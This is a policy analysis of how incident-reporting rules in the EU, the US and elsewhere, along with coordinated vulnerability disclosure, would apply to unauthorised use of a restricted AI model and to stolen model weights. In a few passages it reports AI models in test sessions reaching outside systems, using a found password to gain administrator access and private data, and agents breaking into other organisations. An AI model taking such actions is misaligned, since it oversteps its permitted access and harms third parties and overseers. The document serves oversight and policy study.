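The Act's duties fall on a company that places a model on the EU market. The Act defines this as supplying the model there for the first time, for distribution or use, as part of a commercial activity. The supply can be free, so Anthropic's usage credits don't affect whether a model counts as placed on the market.

On one reading, Anthropic placed Mythos Preview on the market as soon as any partner could use it in the EU. The definition does not require a public launch or a minimum number of customers, so a single partner with engineers in Dublin or Munich might have been enough. The code also gives restricting access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure, so it was evidently meant to cover restricted models.

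On the other reading, Mythos Preview was a closed trial for selected organisations, and Anthropic had not yet offered it on the EU market. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. In May the Commission said it had met Anthropic four or five times but had not discussed access to the company's models, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. That suggests EU institutions could not use Mythos Preview, but a company in the EU might still have had access.

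The first reading seems stronger if any partner used the model in the EU, since these partners were doing real security work with it. The public record does not establish whether any did. The AI Office may know how Anthropic saw the question, because a signatory must normally give the Office a report on a model's risks by the time it places the model on the market.

The Commission told Soares that developers' duties for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AFP that the Act applies from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares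 that the Act is product legislation, built around ideas such as placing something on the market. He said there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before a model is placed on the market.

The Commission's view is easiest to defend for a model that a company later sells in the EU, because the duties could then cover the model's whole lifecycle. It is harder to defend for a model that never reaches the EU market, since the Act defines a provider partly as someone who places a model on that market. Even Regnier's version might not cover the April access, because nobody has shown that the group's websites affected the EU's internal market.

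This uncertainty matters less for Anthropic's later models. The code generally treats different versions of a model as one, including versions with few or no safeguards. If Fable 5.2 is on sale in the EU, as seems likely, Anthropic would struggle to argue that Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model, is outside the Act.

### Was the access a serious cybersecurity breach?

Even if the Act covered Mythos Preview in April, the five-day deadline would apply only if the group's use of the model was a "serious cybersecurity breach", a term the code does not define.

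There is a case for counting the unauthorised access as a serious breach under the code. The code introduces its examples of serious breaches, stolen weights and cyberattacks, with the word "including", which its glossary defines as marking a non-exhaustive list. People without authorisation had used a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release for about two weeks, and had reportedly reached other unreleased models too. The code is also meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks.

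The case against counting this intrusion is somewhat stronger. The code lists "unauthorised access" and "model theft" separately among the risks that a developer must guard against, but its reporting deadlines mention the theft of weights and not unauthorised access. This suggests that the drafters did not mean every intrusion to count. The group did not reach the weights, and Anthropic said it had no evidence of access beyond the vendor's environment.

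Another problem is that the deadlines apply when a model's involvement led to the breach, as when an agent hacks a company. In April, the breach came first and gave people access to the model. The code solves this problem for stolen weights through its definition of exfiltration, but it has no similar definition for unauthorised use.

If the access was reportable, Anthropic's first report would have been due on 26 April if it learned of the access on 21 April, or on 19 April if it learned on 14 April. Only the 19 April deadline falls before Bloomberg's article. EU laws on network and product security may impose separate duties.

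### Does an incident without harm count?

Under the Act's definition, the April access was at most a near miss, because it is not known to have caused any of the four harms. The code does not require a separate report for a near miss.

The five-day category makes this less clear, because someone can steal a model's weights without causing any of the four harms in the Act. The code may treat a serious breach as reportable in itself. That would explain its separate deadline, and it is probably what the drafters intended.

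But under the code, the Act's definition prevails wherever the two conflict. A developer could therefore argue that a theft becomes a serious incident, subject to the five-day deadline, only when it leads to one of the four harms. The Commission might reply that the theft seriously harms the developer's own property, though the developer would still have its copy. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, the 15 May deadline in the hospital example is likely but not certain.

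*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of the EU and California regimes, which found that neither required near misses to be reported. Neither had a way to combine related incidents that are individually too minor to report, or to escalate an incident because the harm would be irreversible. The copying of a model's weights is an example of an irreversible loss.

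### A slower route to the AI Office

The AI Office can still learn of a near miss through the developer's report on the model's risks. A signatory must update that report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting those risks, and the code gives near misses as an example. If Anthropic's case for Mythos Preview relied on letting only vetted people use it, two weeks of use by unvetted people would seem to require an update.

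However, an update could reach the AI Office weeks after an intruder had gone, because the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to update the report and then five business days to give the Office access to it.

The April access also raises a question about Anthropic's security, whether or not the company had to report the incident. Under the code, a developer must plan for attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. It must also plan for insider threats and accidental leaks. A few hobbyists got into Mythos Preview using a contractor's access. If the Act covered the model, the AI Office could reasonably ask how Anthropic had planned for a contractor who let other people in.

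## Mandatory reporting for critical infrastructure and dangerous materials

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require many companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, whether or not anyone has been hurt. It would probably cover large AI developers, but the requirement has not taken effect because CISA has yet to publish the final rule. Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and companies that use radioactive sources already must report thefts immediately.

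### What the 2022 Act requires

The Act applies to "covered entities". These are organisations in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, health care and information technology, that also meet criteria CISA sets in its rule. A covered entity must report a covered cyber incident within 72 hours of when it "reasonably believes" one has occurred, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. It must report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

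The reporting period begins when a company has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which falls somewhere between the first alert and the end of an investigation. In its proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), CISA explained that a company could not wait to report until it was sure that someone had acted without authority. It argued that such delays would greatly weaken its ability to warn other potential victims.

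Under the U.S. Code, the Act excludes an event that "imminently, but not actually" endangers a system or the information on it, which leaves out many near misses. But an intruder who reads confidential files has actually compromised them, even if no harm follows, so the Act, unlike California's law, does not require a death or an injury.

A report must describe the affected systems, the estimated dates of the incident, the weaknesses the intruder used and the defences in place. The company must send updates as it learns more. CISA also proposed that companies keep the relevant records for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026).

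### What a company gains by reporting

Under the U.S. Code, freedom-of-information laws do not apply to these reports, litigants cannot use them as evidence, and nobody can sue a company for submitting one. The protection covers the report and any documents the company created only to prepare it. Someone harmed by the break-in could still sue over it and demand the original logs.

Regulators may not use information obtained solely from a report to act against the company, unless they accept reports to CISA in place of their own. The Act extends its protections to voluntary reports. Because only the reporting duties depend on the final rule, a developer that volunteers a report today appears to have most of this protection already. The developer would keep that protection even if Congress let the 2015 information-sharing Act lapse again on 11 December.

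Under the U.S. Code, if CISA has reason to believe, for example from a news article, that a company failed to report an incident, it can ask the company for information. If the company does not answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA's director can issue a subpoena, which the attorney general can ask a court to enforce. If the Act had applied to Anthropic in April and the company had not reported the incident, CISA could have asked for information on 22 April, the day after Bloomberg's article, and issued a subpoena on 25 April.

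The Act does not set a fine for missing the deadline. But CISA can give prosecutors and regulators information it obtains by subpoena, and they can use it against the company. A company that waits for a subpoena therefore loses some of the protection that a prompt report would have given it.

CISA must share each report with the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours and check immediately whether the incident is part of a continuing threat. If it is, CISA must quickly send anonymised warnings and defensive advice to those who need them. Other federal agencies will have to pass the incident reports they receive to CISA within 24 hours. California's emergency office and the EU's AI Office have no comparable duty to warn anyone.

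### Is the rule in force?

The reporting duties in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will begin on dates set by the final rule. CISA published its proposal on 4 April 2024 and was due to issue the final rule within 18 months, by 4 October 2025. It missed that deadline, then missed targets in May and September 2026. A lapse in funding for its parent department contributed to the delay by preventing planned public meetings, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline*.

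CISA sent the final CIRCIA rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect early in 2027. Until it does, a developer that discovers an intruder has no duty to report under CIRCIA.

The final rule may also differ from the proposal. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) warned that the rule could materially change who must report and what they must report. The answers below are therefore based on the text of the Act and the 2024 proposal.

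### Would the Act cover a large AI developer?

The proposal would probably cover a leading AI developer. AI is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, but a company that builds software and sells it through cloud platforms fits best in information technology. In each sector, the proposal covers every organisation too large to count as a small business. For software companies, that limit is in the tens of millions of dollars of annual revenue, and the leading AI developers take in billions.

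The proposal also covers information technology companies of any size that knowingly supply the federal government. The National Security Agency was already using Mythos Preview in April, so Anthropic would probably have been covered on this ground too.

A developer could reply that officials didn't have AI models in mind when they defined the sector. According to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, CISA relied on old sector descriptions, many from 2015, that were not written to decide who should be regulated. Industry groups and members of Congress have also objected to the breadth of the definition, so CISA may narrow it.

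The Act gives CISA a good reason to keep AI developers covered by the reporting requirement. When deciding who must report, the agency has to consider whether access to a company's "penetration testing tools or techniques" would help someone disrupt critical infrastructure. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The quoted phrase describes Mythos Preview well, though Congress was not thinking of language models in 2022.

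### Would the April access count?

The proposal treats a cyber incident as substantial, and therefore reportable, if it leads to any of four results:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's systems
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations
- a disruption of its business or services
- unauthorised access to its systems or private information through a compromised cloud company, managed service provider or other data host, or through a supply chain compromise

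The Discord group disrupted nothing, so the incident could be reportable only as a loss of confidentiality or as unauthorised access through a supplier. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public, and the group used it for two weeks. But the group did not obtain the weights or customer data, so Anthropic could reasonably argue that any loss of confidentiality was not substantial.

The group got in through a contractor, which is a stronger reason to treat the access as reportable. A data-labelling firm is not obviously a cloud company or data host, but "supply chain compromise" is broader and covers a cyber incident among a system's suppliers that an adversary can use to endanger the system. If an outsider took over a contractor's account, that seems to fit the definition.

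If a contractor willingly shared a login, it is less clear that the supplier was compromised. If a flaw in Anthropic's own systems gave contractors an API key, as the August account may imply, the supplier did nothing wrong and the access might not be reportable. Whether Anthropic had to report the same two weeks of access would then depend on whose mistake let the people in, which is a poor way to decide whether the government needs a warning. CISA probably cannot fix this in the final rule, since it attributes the restriction to the Act.

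It is therefore arguable whether the April access had to be reported. CISA encourages companies that are unsure to report anyway or to call and ask. If Anthropic had reported on 24 April, three days after Bloomberg's article, other federal agencies should have received the report by 25 April. Anthropic's vendor would have had to report separately only if it was itself a covered entity and had suffered a substantial incident.

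Stolen weights are a much easier case, because the theft of a secret model is a substantial loss of confidentiality on almost any reading. The developer that discovers on 10 May that someone copied its weights would have to report under the Act by 13 May, two days before the EU code's deadline and 114 days before California's.

The Act would do less about the summer's testing incidents. It requires the organisation that suffers an incident to report it, so Hugging Face, if covered, would have had to report the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not have reported them.

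### How other cyber reporting rules compare

Other general rules already apply to many companies. The table sets them beside the 2022 Act and tests each on the April access.

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Time limit | Recipient | April access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Act of 2022, not yet in force | Covered entities in 16 sectors | Substantial cyber incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief | CISA | Arguable |
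| EU's NIS2 directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | Significant incident, including one that could cause severe disruption or considerable damage | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a final report a month later | National authority or response team | Unclear, because the directive does not list AI developers as such |
| India's directions of 2022 | Companies, service providers, data centres and government bodies | Any of a list of incidents, including unauthorised access to IT systems | 6 hours from noticing the incident or being told of it | CERT-In, the national response team | Probably, if the directions reached the system involved |
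| Pentagon contract clause | Contractors that handle protected defence information or provide critical support | Incident affecting that information, the systems that hold it or the support | 72 hours from discovery | Department of Defense | No public sign that it applied |
| US securities rule | Listed companies | Incident that the company finds material to investors | 4 business days from that finding | The public, through a securities filing | No, because Anthropic was private |

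India has the broadest trigger of these. Its list of reportable incidents explicitly includes attacks on AI systems, and organisations must keep their logs for 180 days. The six-hour reporting clock also starts when someone else tells the company about an incident, so an outside tip would have started it. If a tip reached Anthropic on the morning of 21 April, the deadline could have passed before Bloomberg published that evening. However, the rule probably does not cover an American vendor's systems merely because the developer has customers in India. A report written within six hours would also contain very little about what the intruders had done.

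The more useful feature of NIS2 is that an incident can be reportable because of the harm it could have caused. The directive covers cloud companies, so the platforms that offered Mythos Preview have their own duties, but none of them is known to have been broken into. Anthropic's duties would depend on whether selling online access to a model makes it a cloud service provider, which European regulators could plausibly argue.

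### Why the securities rule reaches listed companies only

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's rule is meant to protect investors, and it uses a form that only companies with public reporting duties must file. People who buy shares on a stock exchange depend on those filings. Investors in a private company can bargain for information before they invest, and nobody else has a right to it.

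Anthropic was a private company in April, so it had nothing to file. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are publicly traded and offered the model on their platforms, but access by a few unauthorised users to another company's model was hardly material to their shareholders.

A listed developer would still have considerable freedom over when to file. The four business days start when the company decides that an incident is material, and it may not delay that decision unreasonably. If Anthropic had been listed and had decided on Monday 27 April that the incident was material, its filing would have been due on Friday 1 May, ten days after the press report. If it had decided the incident was immaterial, it would not have had to file. A company can delay the filing if the attorney general finds that publishing it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

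Investors can learn about a company's risks before it is listed. Anthropic's filing for a share offering on 26 October contained about 94 pages on risks, more than a confidential version that Reuters had seen earlier, according to Hindustan Times (2026). It described four models that had reached outside computer systems during test sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. A testing partner had left the internet connection on, contrary to its instructions. One model found a stored password, gained administrator access to someone else's system and reached a person's private data.

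Hindustan Times describes the incidents as previously undisclosed, but Anthropic had published an account of very similar ones on 30 July. The newspaper's report probably adds some new detail to mostly known incidents. The detail is useful because it includes a 34-hour session, which means nobody stopped the model for more than a day.

The filing came 88 days after that public account and about six months after the first incident, in April. Anthropic's fundraising plans determined the date. The news coverage does not mention the April access to Mythos Preview. If the filing does, that disclosure came 188 days after Bloomberg's article, too late for anyone to act on it.

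### How laboratories report a lost pathogen

Select agents are pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax, that the US government considers a severe threat to health or agriculture. A laboratory must register with the Federal Select Agent Program before holding one. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the programme.

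When something goes missing, the rules require these steps:

1. A worker who discovers a loss, a suspicious person or a compromised password tells the laboratory's responsible official immediately.
2. On discovering a theft or loss, the laboratory immediately tells the programme and law enforcement. It gives the name and estimated quantity of the agent, where it was and when it probably disappeared.
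3. Within seven days the laboratory sends a full written report on a standard form.

The laboratory must do this even if it has already recovered the agent or identified who took it. It must also tell the programme immediately about a release, which includes any escape from containment and any exposure of a worker, even if nobody has fallen ill.

The programme can do much more in response to a report than most bodies an AI developer might call. Its inspectors can arrive without notice, and it can suspend or revoke a laboratory's registration, which bars the laboratory from holding the agents. The government can also seek fines. Law enforcement is told at the same time, so the search for the material can start while the laboratory is still checking its records.

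The individual worker's duty to report is perhaps the most useful part for AI developers. At OpenAI, a team saw warning signs in late May, but nobody escalated them. A laboratory covered by these regulations cannot leave that choice to the team, because the regulations specify which events staff must report and which official must receive the reports.

### How companies report a missing radioactive source

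Hospitals, oil companies and factories use sealed radioactive sources to treat cancer, inspect welds and measure materials. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or a state acting under an agreement with it, licenses their use. A licensee that loses a large enough quantity of radioactive material must telephone the regulator immediately if it appears the public could be exposed, and must follow up in writing within 30 days.

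For the most dangerous quantities, the rules also cover failed attempts. A licensee that discovers an actual or attempted theft must call the local police immediately and the Commission within four hours. It must also assess suspicious activity that might be connected to a theft and report it to the police where appropriate. The regulators therefore hear of some near misses, which the 2022 Act and California's SB 53 mostly do not cover. The regulators can inspect the licensee, order changes, impose fines and withdraw the licence.

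However fast a reporting rule is, an owner can report a missing radioactive source only after noticing that it is gone. In January 2023 a capsule of caesium-137, smaller than a coin, fell off a lorry in Western Australia. It had left a mine on 12 January, but workers discovered the loss only when they opened its container on 25 January. The loss had gone unnoticed for 13 days, almost as long as the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. The mining company's contractor told the authorities that day, who warned the public two days later, and searchers with radiation detectors found the capsule beside a road on 1 February.

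### How far does the comparison with AI models go?

For setting a reporting deadline, the most important similarity between stolen weights and a stolen pathogen is that the owner cannot disable either remotely. If a developer discovered on 10 May that someone had copied its weights, a rule like the one for select agents would require it to call the programme and the police that day and submit a full report by 17 May, even if it did not know who had taken the weights or what they planned to do.

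A laboratory can discover a missing vial by counting, while copying a file leaves the original in place. But counting won't reveal a theft if the thief takes only a tiny sample from a vial and grows more. Inventories also miss vials that nobody has listed. In July 2014, workers at the National Institutes of Health found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storage room, and no one had been looking for them.

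The comparison with a stolen pathogen is weaker when someone only uses a model through an interface. The Discord group's access was more like entering a laboratory and using its equipment than taking a pathogen away. Anthropic could revoke the access and check its logs to see what the group had asked, whereas a laboratory has no comparable record of what a thief does with a stolen culture.

These advantages make an immediate call less necessary, because the developer can stop the access before calling anyone. Some need remains because the intruder may already have obtained an attack program, and the developer cannot know whether this has happened until someone has read the logs. In the meantime, the developer could send an agency a short first notice.

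The pathogen and radiation systems also depend on regulators knowing in advance who holds the material, because a duty to report a loss works better when the recipient already knows what could be lost. People who work with select agents must first pass an FBI security check. No federal register lists the restricted AI models that exist, and Anthropic left the vetting of its outside testers to vendors.

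### Does mandatory reporting work?

Voluntary reporting misses many attacks. From July 2022, the FBI had secret access to the network of Hive, a criminal group that locked victims' computers and demanded money, so it could compare Hive's victims with those who had come forward. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said in January 2023 that only about 20% of the victims had reported to law enforcement. This suggests that a legal duty could add many reports, though the figure doesn't show how many companies would comply.

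Some organisations ignore even a clear duty to report. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University fell ill with brucellosis after exposure to a select agent. The university was required to tell the CDC immediately but did so only in April 2007, after a watchdog group had asked for its records. The CDC then suspended the university's work with select agents, and the university later paid $1 million. The rule allowed the government to penalise the university for failing to report on time. When OpenAI did not tell the FBI about a 2023 intrusion into its systems, no AI-specific federal rule allowed the government to respond in a similar way.

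Companies that report an incident may have to do so several times. In 2023 a federal council reviewed 52 existing or proposed requirements for reporting cyber incidents, according to Bright Defense. The 2022 Act would add to them. It would also cover about 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors that already report to the Pentagon, Infosecurity Magazine notes. Staff who have to fill in a second form in the first days of an intrusion have less time to read logs.

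The Act lets a company avoid duplicate reports by reporting to another federal agency instead, if that agency requires similar information in a similar time and has an agreement with CISA to share it. Without such an agreement, the company must report twice. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Whether the rule fits them will depend on how many agreements CISA has signed when the reporting duties begin.

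Too many reports could also hide the important ones. CISA estimated that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). It expected over 200,000 reports and costs of more than $2.6 billion by 2033, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2024). That is roughly $13,000 per report, though the total includes the cost of studying the rule, keeping records and running the system. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) records companies' complaints that the broad definition would overwhelm the agency with minor incidents.

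Their complaint has some merit because CISA is short of staff. A report about a restricted model would arrive among tens of thousands of others, and an analyst might dismiss it as trivial if hobbyists had only used the model to build websites for two weeks. According to MeriTalk, on 9 November the agency introduced a more detailed form for voluntary reports, which asks about insider threats and uses standard terms for attackers' methods, so that it can connect incidents that look unrelated. This could help CISA notice the connection if two AI developers reported misuse by contractors at the same vendor.

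A report needs a recipient who can act on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended systems for reporting harm from AI, partly because existing regulators may already have the powers to deal with the harms reported. That is plausible for an attack on a hospital or a bank, which already has a regulator, but less so when someone uses a dangerous model without authorisation and harms nobody, because no existing regulator is clearly responsible for such cases.

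Reporting rules borrowed from an older system can also miss the companies that build AI models. Schwab and colleagues examined rules in 20 jurisdictions without a leading AI developer of their own and found that duties to report AI incidents mostly run through channels built for other purposes. Those duties tend to fall on companies the older rules already covered, such as banks or online platforms that use AI, and rarely on the model's developer. The 2022 Act could avoid this gap in the United States, but only if CISA's final definition of a covered entity still includes the large AI developers.

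## Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in software tells its maker privately and publishes the details after an agreed time. Security researchers were giving software makers such private warnings long before governments wrote rules on reporting cyber incidents. The practice matters for restricted AI models because these models can find many flaws, and an intruder who uses one may find the same flaws its developer does.

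### From private report to public notice

A flaw usually goes through these steps:

1. The finder reports it to the software's maker, known as the vendor.
2. If the vendor doesn't answer, or if the flaw affects many vendors, the finder can ask a coordinator for help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University.
3. The vendor confirms the flaw and writes a patch. Meanwhile, everyone who knows about the flaw observes an embargo, an agreement to say nothing until a set date.
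4. An authorised body, often the vendor, assigns a CVE identifier, a number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw.
5. On the agreed date the vendor releases the patch and a public notice, and the CVE record is published.
6. Users install the patch.

*From PHP2Shell To NISG 2026* (2026), by the Austrian law firm Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners, points out that a flaw can have an identifier before anything about it is public. Anyone who sees the identifier during the embargo therefore learns that a patch is probably coming.

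Users are often slow to install patches. In a survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). These providers run systems for other organisations, so their delays also leave their customers exposed.

### The standard time limits

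Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, whether or not a patch exists. A vendor therefore cannot delay publication by ignoring CERT/CC's email, though it can negotiate the date. CERT/CC may publish earlier if attackers are exploiting the flaw, or later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard.

Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor releases a fix in that time, the team waits 30 days after the release before publishing, so that users can install it. For a flaw reported on 1 March, CERT/CC would publish on 15 April and Project Zero on 30 May. If the vendor released a patch on 20 May, Project Zero would wait until 19 June. It allows only seven days for a fix when attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

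In July 2025 Project Zero also began a trial in which it announces the affected vendor and product, and when the deadline expires, about a week after reporting a flaw. Willis (2025) announced the trial for the team as a way to increase transparency. Companies that build on the affected product can prepare for a patch, but attackers also learn where to look. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) had "mixed feelings" about the change.

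A deadline is useful because a vendor may otherwise leave a flaw unfixed for years. In 2024, an outside audit of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, found signs of a serious flaw. PHP's maintainers could not agree on a fix that would not break other software, and they knew of no way to use the flaw to take over a server. Work stopped and restarted for months, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

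### When many companies share one flaw: PHP2Shell

In August 2026, researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz, working with OpenAI's Patch the Planet project, found that this flaw and a related one could let a stranger run code on a web server. The two flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, affected every PHP version released in the previous decade, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

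A patch from the PHP project alone would not have protected most websites, because many get PHP through a Linux distribution, a hosting company or a ready-made software image. The project therefore gave these distributors the patch in advance so they could all release it at 14:00 UTC on 22 October. The embargo failed two days early. The table combines times from Infosecurity Magazine with the PHP Foundation's account, as relayed in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026).

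| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy server records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE identifiers spread on forums and social media |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP warns users and moves the release forward to 21 October |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly posts a video of a working attack, then deletes it, but copies spread |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the first of several new attack attempts |
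| 21 October, 07:41 | The software supplier Chainguard releases images containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches |

The identifiers leaked because somebody passed on the message without mentioning the embargo. A consultant known as petecooper posted them on the forum Hacker News, along with the range of affected versions, and others were leaking the news too. The consultant later apologised and said his contact had told him there was no embargo, and that her own contact had told her the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*.

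Chainguard received the patch under embargo and deliberately released it more than six hours early. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replies that those reports do not hold up. Amazon's findings give Lorenc some support because they date the new attack attempts to more than five hours before Chainguard's release, but nobody knows whether those attempts would have worked on a real website. The early release protected Chainguard's users but gave attackers a fix to study before most other websites could install it.

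Attackers can compare patched software with the old version to find what changed. The network company Fastly explains in *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* that a defensive filter can also reveal a flaw, because anyone can send requests to see which ones it blocks. Fastly was criticising a competitor that had switched on such a filter before the release, so it had a commercial reason to complain, but its technical argument is sound.

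An embargo depends largely on trust. Companies commonly use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels, to mark who may read a message, but Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* acknowledges that the labels are not legally binding. Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners note that under Austrian law someone who unlawfully discloses a flaw early may have to pay damages if the disclosure causes harm. That rule would be hard to apply to a consultant who had heard about the flaw third-hand and believed he was free to share it.

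Cloudflare, a network company, counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the patches were released, hundreds of thousands within two hours of the release, and then millions. London's Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services took websites offline, and Australia's signals intelligence agency took down the site that carried its advice on the flaws.

Three weeks later, only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed, mostly through firewalls with exposed administration pages, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Some experts told ITPro that the threat had seemed worse than it was, because the attack is difficult to carry out on a live system. But by 19 November, investigators had linked suspected Chinese hackers to a breach of a US government-affiliated network, and one firm had found dozens of compromised firewalls,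 according to Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026).

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU has made part of this practice compulsory. Since 11 September 2026 the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting in their products, as well as severe incidents that affect the products' security. European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out three stages:

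- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware
- a full notification within 72 hours of becoming aware
- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident

For a severe incident, the manufacturer has one month to submit its final report, counted from when it submits the 72-hour notification. By the time it submits that notification, it must also have described what users can do to protect themselves, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Reporting Started Last Friday, September 11* (2026).

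Manufacturers file reports through a single online platform run by ENISA. Each report goes to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) in the country where the manufacturer has its main EU establishment, and normally to ENISA at the same time. The first CSIRT passes it to its counterparts in every other EU country where the product is available. In exceptional cases it can delay this on security grounds, for instance if wider circulation might help attackers. The manufacturer must also tell affected users and, where appropriate, all users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*.

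Manufacturers do not have to report a flaw that nobody is exploiting, so the earlier part of the disclosure process remains voluntary. The Act does cover products they stopped selling years ago, if people still use them. Fines for failing to report can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

There is little evidence yet of how well the system works. ENISA has upgraded the platform since launch, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, but does not appear to have published how many reports it has received. At launch, manufacturers had to fill in a web form, and a report sent to the wrong CSIRT could be void. ENISA left voluntary reports and near misses for a later phase, according to Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*.

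Companies also have to decide when they became "aware". Aurimas Bakas, who runs the compliance firm Copla, notes that a customer may tell a sales manager about an attack before the security team hears of it. In Help Net Security's *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn't stop for weekends* (2026), he advises companies to define awareness in writing, put one person on call with authority to start the reporting clock, and record the time of each decision. An AI developer could apply the same advice to an intrusion, particularly since OpenAI failed in May to escalate a warning from its own staff. Dan Jones of the security company Tanium warns that the engineers who write the 24-hour notice are often also trying to fix the flaw (*Cyber resilience reporting*).

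The Act would probably not have required Anthropic to report the April access, even if the reporting duty had already begun. It generally excludes standalone cloud services, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), and Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview on remote servers. The Act does cover a remote service that a product needs to perform one of its functions, so a downloadable programming tool that depends on a model might be covered. Even then, unauthorised users building websites with the model would not obviously make the tool less secure for anyone else. If they used the model to attack a browser, the browser's maker would have to report the attack within 24 hours of learning of it.

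### CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws

CISA publishes a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which helps organisations decide what to patch first. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and users have a clear remedy, such as a patch.

The directive that created the catalogue in November 2021 binds federal civilian agencies. They must fix each listed flaw by a date CISA sets, which by default is two weeks away for recent flaws and six months away for those with identifiers from before 2021. CISA can shorten these periods when the danger is grave. The directive does not bind the armed forces, state governments or private companies, though CISA urges everyone to follow the catalogue.

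A flaw that an intruder has merely found with a restricted model would not qualify for the catalogue, because nobody has exploited it yet and it may have neither an identifier nor a patch. CISA could still issue a general alert, but it could not use the catalogue to make agencies act until someone had exploited the flaw.

### Proposals for reporting flaws in AI systems

AI systems have flaws of their own, such as jailbreaks. A developer that hosts its model can change the safeguards for all users at once, without waiting for them to install anything. But it may only be able to make a jailbreak less reliable, and the same jailbreak often works on competitors' models.

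Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for disclosing AI flaws in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They recommended a standard report form, programmes through which developers accept reports from outsiders, and a centre that would pass each report to every developer the flaw might affect, roughly as CERT/CC does for software.

They also called for safe harbours, which are promises not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing a model in good faith. Bommasani and colleagues argue that safe harbours for outside evaluators would reveal more information than developers disclose themselves. Someone misusing a model could claim to be a researcher, but a safe harbour can address much of this problem by requiring people to report promptly and do no more than they need to demonstrate the flaw. Under those terms, a contractor who told Anthropic on 7 April about a route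 into Mythos Preview might have been protected, but one who used that route for two weeks would not have been.

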